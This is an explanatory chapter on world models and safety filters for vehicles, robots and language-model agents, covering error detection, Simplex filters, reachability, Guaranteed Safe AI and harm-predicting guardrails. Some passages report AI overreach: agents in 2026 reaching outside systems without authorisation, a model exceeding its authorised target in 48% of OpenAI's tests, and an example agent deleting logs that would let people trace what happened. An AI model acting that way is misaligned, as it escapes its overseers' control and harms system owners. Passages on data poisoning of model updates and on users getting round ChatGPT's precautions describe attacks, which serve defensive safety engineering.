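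The prediction error jumped as soon as the car moved from the simulator to the laboratory floor. When the researchers later put socks on its rear wheels to reduce grip, the car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error barely rose. The error in the predicted rate of turning peaked clearly, but averaging it with the other errors hid the peak. With 20 measured quantities, for example, a fivefold increase in one error raises the average by only 20%. A safety engineer would set a separate threshold for each quantity that matters and accept more false alarms.

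False alarms are a problem even with one threshold. If the values were independent and followed a bell curve, one in 370 would lie beyond three standard deviations, and a car that checks 20 times a second would raise a false alarm about every 19 seconds. Real values don't meet either assumption, but the order of magnitude explains why designers wait for several alarms in a row, which delays detection. Comparing the error with a recent average may also never trigger an alarm for slow changes, such as brakes wearing out over months, because the average shifts along with the error.

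This check can also miss changes in other people's behaviour. Suppose the share of pedestrians who step in front of the vehicle rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model allows for pedestrians both stepping out and staying put, neither outcome will register as surprising. The change shows up only in a count over many encounters, as about ten pedestrians in 1,000 stepping out instead of one. While that count accumulates, the vehicle encounters the hazard ten times as often as before.

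### Updating the model in service

After an alarm, a system can slow down, stop or learn. Domberg and Schildbach's system keeps driving, collects new recordings and trains the world model and the policy on them until its internal measures settle. On the laboratory floor, the car at first got too close to the walls and crashed, but its driving stabilised after about eight minutes. After the change to socks, it learned to drive a little more slowly. A simulated four-legged robot with one weakened leg walked steadily again after an average of about four minutes over nine runs, though the researchers also show a run in which it never recovered.

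Learning of this kind corrects the model for lasting changes, such as a weak motor or a different floor, but it is too slow to help with the first wet stop, which is over in 1.6 seconds. The system also collects its data while its model is wrong, which is acceptable for a miniature car but not for a vehicle among people.

The choice of data matters as much as the amount. Hansen and Wang updated their world model for ten new tasks, using 50 recordings per task collected in different ways. They then ran a planner with the model and scored the planner's performance from 0 to 1, where random actions scored 0.118. Image quality is in decibels, and higher is better.

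| Recordings used for the update | Image quality | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high hallucination score | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 | 0.390 |

Updating the world model with recordings of an idle agent doubled its image quality but made the planner worse. The updated model could generate images of the scene, but its training data did not show how actions affect it. Approving the update based on image quality would have put a worse planner into service. The scores average only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

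Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination comes mainly from missing data, and that their detectors can guide which data to collect. The table supports this for simulated tasks, where trying a badly predicted action does no harm. A real vehicle would have to try the manoeuvres its model predicts worst, which is dangerous. More data also doesn't help if the model can't distinguish the conditions. If wet and dry stops are equally common and look alike, a model trained on squared error predicts 4 m/s² for both. The planner then brakes 14.5 m from the obstacle, and on a wet road the vehicle still hits it at 3.6 m/s.

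An update can also erase what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Domberg and Schildbach exclude recordings made before a change from the new training data, because the old dynamics may no longer apply. A vehicle whose model has adapted to rain brakes too early on the first dry day, which is harmless, but after a dry summer the model may predict braking on wet roads poorly when rain returns in autumn. Earlier methods that Domberg and Schildbach describe keep a separate model for each condition and add a new one when no existing model predicts well. This preserves what the older models learned, but each new model must be trained from scratch.

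Bad data can do more damage than forgetting because it can stop the detector from raising an alarm. Suppose a fault makes the speed sensor read 9 m/s when the vehicle drives at 10 m/s. The vehicle covers more ground than predicted, which triggers the alarm. If the alarm triggers an update, the model learns to predict one metre of travel per step from a reading of 9 m/s. The prediction error disappears and the alarm stops, but the sensor still reads low, so a limit of 10 m/s on the reading permits a true speed of about 11 m/s. An attacker could also plant such data, and Wang and colleagues list an attack on the update stage called TrojanWorld. The system therefore has to establish whether the world or the sensor has changed before any update, for example by using a second sensor of a different type.

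Every update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If a developer has shown that one version of the model causes at most one collision in ten million stops, the figure applies only to that version. If the model retrains itself every evening, the vehicle uses an untested version each day, and a training loss that has levelled off shows only that this version fits its recent data. Developers can avoid this by keeping the tested model in service while they train a copy, and releasing the copy only after it has passed the old tests as well as new ones. Until then, the vehicle has to drive more slowly in the rain.

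A narrower update needs less retesting. In the braking example, the system could leave the networks unchanged and estimate only the deceleration from its latest stops, as classical adaptive controllers do. Domberg and Schildbach describe such controllers as robust and quick to learn, but limited to fairly simple systems that engineers can describe with equations. The designer can also let the vehicle lower its estimate from 5 to 3 m/s² by itself but require an engineer's approval to raise it again.

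## Safety filters, fallback controllers and what their guarantees cover

Before a vehicle's first stop of the day, its software can't determine whether the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² or only 3 m/s² on that road. The planner can still assume 5 m/s² if a simpler component, designed for 3 m/s², checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that people could use complicated control software without verifying all of it.

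The planner is the main controller, and a fallback controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a standstill. At each step, a safety filter lets the planner's action through only if the fallback controller could bring the system to a safe state afterwards. Otherwise the fallback takes over. Engineers have to verify the filter and the fallback, but not the planner, which may be a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which combines newly developed control laws with a simpler set based on those of the older 747.

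The arrangement needs a safe state that the fallback can reach. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft can't.

### A filter for the braking vehicle

Let the fallback be full braking, and suppose it always achieves at least 3 m/s². The filter guards only against contact with the obstacle and leaves the 2 m margin to the planner. It adds 1.4 m for sensor error, the margin calculated earlier for a risk of one in a thousand. It accepts an action if the next state satisfies

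$$\hat d_{t+1} \ge 1.4 + \frac{\hat v_{t+1}^2}{2 \cdot 3} .$$

At 10 m/s, the right-hand side is 16.7 + 1.4 = 18.1 m. The vehicle covers 1 m per step, so the filter accepts driving on at a gap of 20 m and rejects it at 19 m. The planner alone would have driven on until the gap was 12 m. On the wet road, the vehicle now stops 2.3 m from the obstacle instead of hitting it at 5.3 m/s.

On a dry road, the same filter delays the vehicle. If the fallback keeps control until the vehicle stands still, the vehicle stops 9 m from the obstacle and has to start again to cover the remaining 7 m to its planned position. If the filter instead returns control as soon as the planner's next action passes the check, the vehicle brakes in short bursts and reaches its planned position in a little over 3 seconds, compared with 2.8 without the filter.

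The filter protects the vehicle only when its assumptions hold. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 m to stop, but the filter lets it continue until only 19 m remain.

### Tube MPC

The filter's rule fits on one line because the vehicle has only a gap and a speed. For more complicated systems, control theory has general methods of working out which actions are safe. Tube MPC, a form of robust MPC, builds the protection into the planner. David Mayne and colleagues published the standard version for linear systems in 2005. It assumes that the true state $x$ changes according to

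$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t + w_t ,$$

where engineers know the matrices $A$ and $B$, and the disturbance $w_t$, which includes any model error, always lies in a known set $W$. The planner computes a plan with states $\bar x_t$ and actions $\bar a_t$ as if there were no disturbance. A feedback rule with a fixed matrix $K$ then steers the real system back towards the plan:

$$a_t = \bar a_t + K(x_t - \bar x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} - \bar x_{t+1} = (A + BK)(x_t - \bar x_t) + w_t .$$

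Suppose the feedback removes 20% of any deviation from the plan at each step, and a disturbance adds at most 5 cm. A deviation of 25 cm shrinks to 20 cm and grows back to at most 25 cm, so a system that starts on its plan stays inside a tube of radius 25 cm around it. If every plan keeps at least 1.25 m away from people, the robot keeps at least 1 m away. With a suitable condition on the end of each plan, the method also guarantees that a planner that finds an admissible plan at the start will find one at every later step.

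Plans must leave some control force unused so that the feedback can correct errors. If a vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s², for example, its plans might use only 4 m/s², so that it can still brake harder if needed.

The proof applies only if $W$ contains the learned model's error at every state and action the system may reach, and no test set can establish that it does. Engineers can enlarge $W$ to be safe, but the tube may then become too wide for any plan to fit between the obstacles.

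### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe. The filter looks for the action closest to the planner's that doesn't let this number fall too fast:

$$\min_a \|a - a^{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

If the system starts in a safe state and meets the condition at every step, then $h(x_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t h(x_0) \ge 0$, so it never leaves the safe set. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the system can lose at most 5% of its remaining margin per step.

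The filter needs a model that predicts $h(x_{t+1})$ and an $h$ for which every safe state has an available action that meets the condition. Finding such an $h$ is the hard part. The gap alone does not work as $h$ for the vehicle. At 3 m from the obstacle and 10 m/s, the gap is positive, but no action can keep it above the required 2.85 m after the next step. The function $h = d - 1.4 - v^2/6$ works because braking at 3 m/s² shortens the gap and the required stopping distance by the same amount.

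Younger's planner uses this condition with $\alpha = 0.05$ at every step of a plan, and defines $h$ as the estimated distance to the nearest hazard minus a margin. This $h$ doesn't account for speed, so a fast-moving robot may have no action that meets the condition. Younger also acknowledges that the planner enforces the condition only in the learned model.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of requiring someone to find a suitable function. Engineers supply the dynamics $f$, the available actions and a margin $\ell(x)$ that is negative in a failure. The method then solves

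$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_a V\big(f(x,a)\big)\Big\} .$$

The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts optimally from state $x$ onward. If $V(x)$ is negative, no action can prevent a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The safety policy takes the best action in each state and serves as the fallback controller. If the solution is exact and the dynamics are correct, this policy keeps the system out of failure forever from any state where $V$ is not negative.

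For the braking vehicle, one can solve the equation by hand. If $\ell$ is the gap $d$, then $V = d - v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the deceleration. With a gap of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s, $V$ is 2 m for a deceleration of 5 m/s² and −4.7 m for 3 m/s². Engineers who don't know the deceleration can use the lowest value of $V(f(x,a))$ over all the decelerations they consider possible, so that the guarantee holds for each of them.

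Researchers usually solve the equation by storing $V$ for a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the vehicle's grid has 10,000 entries. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so its grid would have $10^{24}$ entries. For systems of that size, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$, but the proof no longer applies.

### Reachability inside a learned model

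Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as equations. Nobody has a formula for how sweets slide out of an open bag when a robot pulls at it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore run the reachability calculation inside a learned world model. They call the result a latent safety filter and build it as follows:

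1. They train a world model on recordings that include successes, random movements and failures.
2. They label images as safe or failed and train a classifier, $\ell(z)$, to tell the two apart from the latent state $z$.
3. They let a reinforcement learning algorithm practise in the model's rollouts until it has learned an approximate $V(z)$ and a safety policy. For the simulated car, these rollouts last only 25 steps, which limits how far they drift from the training data.
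4. At run time, the safety policy takes over from any other controller, including a human operator, when $V$ gets too low.

The learned monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. The filter reduced the safety failures of a policy trained by imitation by 63.6%, so more than a third remained. On a real Franka arm, the filter corrected an operator's movements that would have spilled a bag of Skittles, and it also worked with bag colours and backgrounds not in the training data.

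The calculation is weaker than the classical one even if the world model is good. The classifier can mislabel a state, and a network only approximates $V$. The method also discounts the future, so a distant failure lowers $V$ less than it should, and designers must compensate by switching at a threshold above zero. When the model predicts several possible next states, the formula averages their values. An action with a 95% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 5% chance of leading to −1 averages 0.9 and passes. Nakamura and colleagues note that the formula could use the worst of several samples instead.

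The dependence on the world model is more serious. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. On a wet road, a latent filter that has learned braking from dry roads would compute $V = 2$ m for the vehicle 12 m from the obstacle and let it drive on, although the true value is −4.7 m.

A filter that uses the same world model as the planner tends to miss the same actions that the planner misjudges. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous action in 1% of cases and the filter misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, one action in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If both make the same mistakes, the rate can be one in 100. Wang and colleagues warn of this common-mode failure in systems whose parts share representations and data. A Simplex arrangement therefore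 needs a filter that is independent of the planner as well as simpler.

The filter in *AnySafe*, a later extension of the method, lets the user specify a failure with an image. This works because the filter is trained with random images from the data as possible failures, which makes $V$ a function of the constraint too. Another extension, UNISafe (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*), treats unfamiliar latent states as failures and detects them by disagreement within an ensemble.

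### When the filter's model is wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what latent filters do when the world model is wrong. Their first test used a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. They trained its world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone around an obstacle in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. They compared their own filter with the original latent filter, with UNISafe, and with ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold when the estimated safety value doesn't match the target it learned from.

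| Filter | Sign of model error it uses | Response in the slippery zone |
|---|---|---|
| Original latent filter | None | None, and the car collides |
| UNISafe | Disagreement in an ensemble | Score stays below its threshold until the collision |
| ACoFi | Mismatch between the value estimate and its training target | Score stays at zero for several steps, and the car collides |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | Distance between predicted and observed latent state | Error rises at once, and the car steers away |

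The ensemble's predictions were wrong inside the zone, but its uncertainty score was no higher there than outside, because all its members had learned the same speed from the same data. ACoFi failed because it compares two quantities that both come from the faulty world model, so they can match even when both are wrong.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. At each step, it calculates the distance $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ between the latent state that the encoder infers from the new observation and the one the model predicted. It then searches all latent states within a radius $\bar q_{t+1}$ of the next prediction for the least safe one:

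$$\bar V = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le \bar q_{t+1}} V(z) .$$

If $\bar V$ is at or below the threshold, the safety policy takes over. The radius grows with the model's prediction error, so the filter rarely interferes when the model predicts well.

### The conformal update and its theorem

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. The filter picks a radius $q_t$ large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the errors seen so far, and corrects that share after every step:

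$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t) .$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the accepted share of such misses, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of correction. In the simulated arm experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05. Each miss then raises the target share by 4 percentage points and each error within the radius lowers it by 1, so the changes balance when one error in five is a miss.

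A very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to any physical situation, so Cao and Bansal cap it at $q_{\max}$. To set the cap for the simulated arm, they found the 90th-percentile error in each of 100 calibration trajectories, then chose a cap that covered this value for 95% of the trajectories. The filter starts at the cap and reduces the radius as it collects data.

Their theorem limits how often the model error exceeds the capped radius, $\bar q_t = \min(q_t, q_{\max})$. The first half of the proof concerns the update. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method makes $q_t$ infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, every step counts as a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

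$$r_T = \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda} .$$

This holds for any data whatever. The second half concerns the cap, which causes additional misses. If the new trajectory is statistically interchangeable with the calibration trajectories, then with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ these affect at most a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the steps. With the same probability, the total share $m_T$ of steps in which the error exceeds the capped radius therefore satisfies

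$$m_T \le r_T + \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} .$$

With the simulation's settings, $r_T$ is $17/T$. Over 100 steps, by the theorem, there is a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 47% of steps. Over very long trajectories, this limit approaches 30%. For the real robot, Cao and Bansal used looser calibration settings, which raise the long-run limit to 45% and lower the probability to 75%.

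These percentages describe prediction error, and the theorem puts no bound on accidents. A miss need not cause an accident, but the misses may all occur in the moments before a vase tips over. Even when the true latent state lies within the radius, the filter evaluates it with a $V$ learned from the faulty world model and may wrongly rate it as safe.

### Failures and unfinished tasks

In a second simulation, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When the researchers created larger errors by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying its observations, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original filter and ACoFi.

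UNISafe had even fewer failures under these changes, but it left many tasks unfinished. It often classified the scene as unfamiliar and called the safety policy repeatedly until the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the policy that normally controls the arm had never learned to resume after an interruption. They point out that breaking a vase is irreversible, while leaving a task unfinished damages nothing. That holds for a robot working at a shelf, but a surgical robot that stops mid-operation may harm the patient.

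In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed elsewhere. The researchers trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. They then replayed 120 recorded movements with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In each of three conditions, 20 of the recordings had originally failed and 20 had succeeded, so the researchers could count both the failures that a filter prevented and the successes that it turned into failures.

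In familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the original filter and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many. When observations were ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second on this robot, the best of the other filters rescued 50% fewer throws than Cao and Bansal's. They suspect that an ensemble treats old images as normal and so responds too weakly.

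With 20 recordings per condition, small differences between filters would mean little, but halving the number of rescues is a large difference. The replays could not test whether a robot finishes its task after an intervention, because the recorded commands stay the same after an intervention. Searching for the least safe state raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still within the 67 milliseconds available.

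Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It had time to react to the slippery zone because the car sped up before it reached the obstacle, but it would not have time to react to worn brakes. The filter itself can also violate the theorem's assumption that new trajectories are interchangeable with those in the calibration data, because the safety policy may produce movements absent from that data when it steps in. Even so, this filter is a clear improvement on those that never compare the model's predictions with what happens.

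### Guaranteed Safe AI

Reachability proves something about a model that engineers have written down. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three components, which would look like this for the braking vehicle:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Engineers may write it by hand, so the term is broader here than a learned network. For the vehicle, it says that full braking achieves between 3 and 5 m/s², that the measured gap is at most 1.4 m too long, and that the obstacle stands still.
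- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable. Here, the vehicle must never touch the obstacle.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows.

The vehicle provably stops before contact. The filter keeps the measured gap at or above 1.4 m plus $v^2/6$, so the true gap is at least $v^2/6$, and full braking at 3 m/s² or more stops the vehicle within that distance.

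For harder cases, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. If that bound can't be obtained, they accept an estimate of it that becomes exact as computation increases. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to supply such guarantees.

One argument for safety guarantees is that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Another argument comes from bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But this example supports a combination of methods, since engineers also test their materials and add generous margins for what the theory leaves out.

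They also write that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. A proof based on a model of how drivers used to behave would then lose its value too.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, with a verified "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop such guarantees in the programme's applications strand.

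Dalrymple has since cancelled the strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that strand to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

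Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. ARIA has dropped a planned second call for physical applications, but projects from the first call will run to completion. The thesis still lists transport, industrial processes and medical devices as later goals and leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that year, so it may well finish without a demonstration on a vehicle or a robot.

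### A proof about a model and a proof about the world

ARIA's *Funded projects* defines a proof certificate as a checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. The controller may still violate the specification in the real world, because the model may be wrong. For example, the braking vehicle crashes on ice even though its proof remains valid.

Supporters can reply that the model should be deliberately pessimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to allow for more than can actually happen. The range of 3 to 5 m/s² does this for braking, and the vehicle loses only some time as a result. Pessimism about people slows the vehicle much more. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out 3 m ahead at any moment, a vehicle that can count on only 3 m/s² of braking must pass at no more than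 4.2 m/s (15 km/h), which is far too slow for most traffic. A less pessimistic model permits normal speeds, but then the proof depends on an assumption about pedestrians that may be false.

Ammann proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the mathematical model. She also describes a Simplex arrangement of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and would certify the behaviour of all three together with a proof. Like Cao and Bansal's filter, the check is reactive, so it can come too late.

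A proof makes its assumptions explicit. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people can concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. Some assumptions can be tested directly, such as whether the brakes achieve 3 m/s² on wet asphalt, which an engineer can check on a track, but nobody can test whether a learned model's error stays below a given level for every possible camera image.

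HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, provides evidence that such proofs can be worth having. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a computer program matches its mathematical description much more closely than a road does, so this success provides little evidence that proofs about driving near pedestrians or on ice would be as reliable.

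For a vehicle with a learned planner, a small hand-written model inside an independent filter is therefore easier to defend than a proof about the learned model. The protection is still incomplete because the filter's rule relies on a measured distance to the obstacle, which in traffic often comes from a neural network that must first recognise the obstacle. If the network misses a pedestrian, the verified filter has no distance to check.

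## Language-model agents that predict before they act

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A language-model agent is a program that lets the model act, for example by clicking on web pages, running commands or sending email, and feeds the results back to the model. LeCun counts these agents as reactive. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, although he expects them to do well in coding and mathematics, where reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols.

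His claim combines the questions of whether a language model has learned how actions change the world and whether the agent compares predicted outcomes before it acts.

### A theorem about capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They prove this by showing how to recover the model from the agent's choices alone.

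Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to know whether an agent has learned this. The experimenter asks the agent to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A good agent turns right when $k$ is 60 and left when $k$ is 80. Its choice switches at 70, so the experimenter can find the probability the agent has learned by varying $k$ and watching which way it turns, without looking inside the agent.

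In general, let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate obtained this way. Let $n$ be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle. Its failure rate $\delta$ means that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

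With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate for the door is off by at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. Rare hazards often have probabilities this low, so an agent could meet the theorem's condition without having learned that such a hazard can happen.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. A crash or a permanently deleted file violates the last assumption, because the agent cannot return to the earlier state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state or choose actions at random, but still assumes finitely many states and a way back from each.

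Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a partial world model from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, meaning goals due right after its first action.

LeCun can accept the theorem and still deny that language models are general enough for it to apply. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states, not on a language model. They also see their result as a reason to build explicitly model-based systems, and cite LeCun's architecture as one example.

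The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent plans, because the agent may never use that model to compare alternatives. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous and that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing one.

### What language models predict correctly

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, measured how often language models make false statements about worlds in which a program can compute the right answer. They used grid games, chess and records of work on a Linux command line. The causal questions in the grid games concern mechanisms such as fire, floods and pressure plates. One of them asks which tiles will still be passable at a later time step. These are the error rates of two models, both with extended reasoning:

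| Question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: what is there now | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Grid: cause and effect | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Chess: position after hypothetical moves | 1.0% | 48.0% |
| Command line: cause and effect | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Command line: "cannot determine" is correct | 23.1% | 39.4% |

GPT-5.5 got three quarters of the causal grid questions and nearly all of the chess questions right, so it has some ability to predict, but it isn't dependable. If a plan needed five predictions as hard as the grid questions and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 23% of the time. The low error rate on the command-line questions is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because many of those questions are about the cause of something that has already happened.

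More reasoning didn't reliably help. Opus 4.6 made fewer causal errors in the grid without extended reasoning (20.1%). Liu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states, much as errors build up in a rollout.

The models also relied on written text more than on their own observations. In one level, a notice board with accurate rules raised Opus 4.6's error rate from 28% to 42%. In another, even strong models partly relied on a signpost that contradicted their observations. This is a serious weakness in an agent that reads web pages, where text may be out of date or planted by an attacker.

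The *HalluWorld* tests either give the model the rules or require it to infer them from a record. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent must discover the rules by playing. Buntz (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the agent must also infer the games' goals and plan without instructions.

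OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is newer than the models in *HalluWorld*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game and stores information between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra learned a world model in words while playing. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it had developed itself.

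Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none.

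The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation. Astra's 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with other companies' models. As TNW points out, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

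These results refute LeCun's general claim but not a narrower version of it, because the games follow exact rules that a model can write as symbols, and he had already made an exception for symbolic work. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a language model can predict how a cup will slip in a gripper or how a car will brake on a wet road.

### Simulating an action before taking it

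Even a model that predicts well makes a reactive agent if nothing in the agent uses the predictions. A software agent can use them in a loop much like MPC:

1. The language model proposes several possible actions.
2. For each one, it describes in words what the web page or the files would look like afterwards.
3. It scores each description by how far it advances the task and whether it breaks a rule.
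4. The program carries out the best action, reads the real result and starts again.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. It could delete the system's log files, compress them or empty the browser's cache. Deleting the logs frees the most space and causes no visible problem, but nobody can then trace what happened on the machine. An agent that predicts this can compress the logs instead.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early system of this kind. It clearly outperformed reactive agents on three sets of web tasks. It was also competitive with tree search, in which the agent tries actions on the real website and goes back when they fail, and was four to five times as efficient. Unlike tree search, WebDreamer doesn't rely on going back, which is often impossible on a live site. The same researchers trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B,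 on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web interaction. It matched GPT-4o as a predictor and surpassed it after further training on the particular sites.

An agent with this loop is a planner, whatever kind of network makes its predictions. LeCun's distinction between planners and language-model agents therefore depends on how the agent is programmed, and a developer can turn a language-model agent into a planner by adding the loop.

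Prediction is most useful before irreversible actions. An agent can't take back a confidential spreadsheet or a secret access key once it has sent it. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case that they observed. An agent setting up a programming project may change the system version of Python. The project then runs, but other services that depended on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

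Prediction saves much more time when harm is hard to reverse. As a rough example, if 1% of actions are harmful and prediction catches half of them, it prevents harm in one action out of 200. If the harm takes one minute to undo, this saves an average of 0.3 seconds per action. If it takes ten hours of reinstalling, the average saving is three minutes. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile only in the second case, and false alarms reduce its value.

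Developers can also make the action reversible, a precaution that works even when the prediction is wrong. For example, the agent can work on a copy of the files, move them to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or leave an email as a draft for a person to send.

### Guardrails that predict harm

An agent that is skilled at multi-step tasks can still exceed its limits. In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents reached outside systems without authorisation. After one of these, an intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, but OpenAI ran the test itself and it covered only one kind of overreach.

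An agent can use prediction to pursue any objective, so researchers have also begun to use it in separate safety checks. SafePred, by Chen and colleagues, is a safety filter for agents that operate a computer. It gives a language model a list of rules, the current screen and the proposed action. The model predicts the next screen and the action's longer-term effect on the task, then lists the rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and its plan. SafePred does not use step-by-step rollouts because Chen and colleagues consider them unreliable on changing or hostile web pages.

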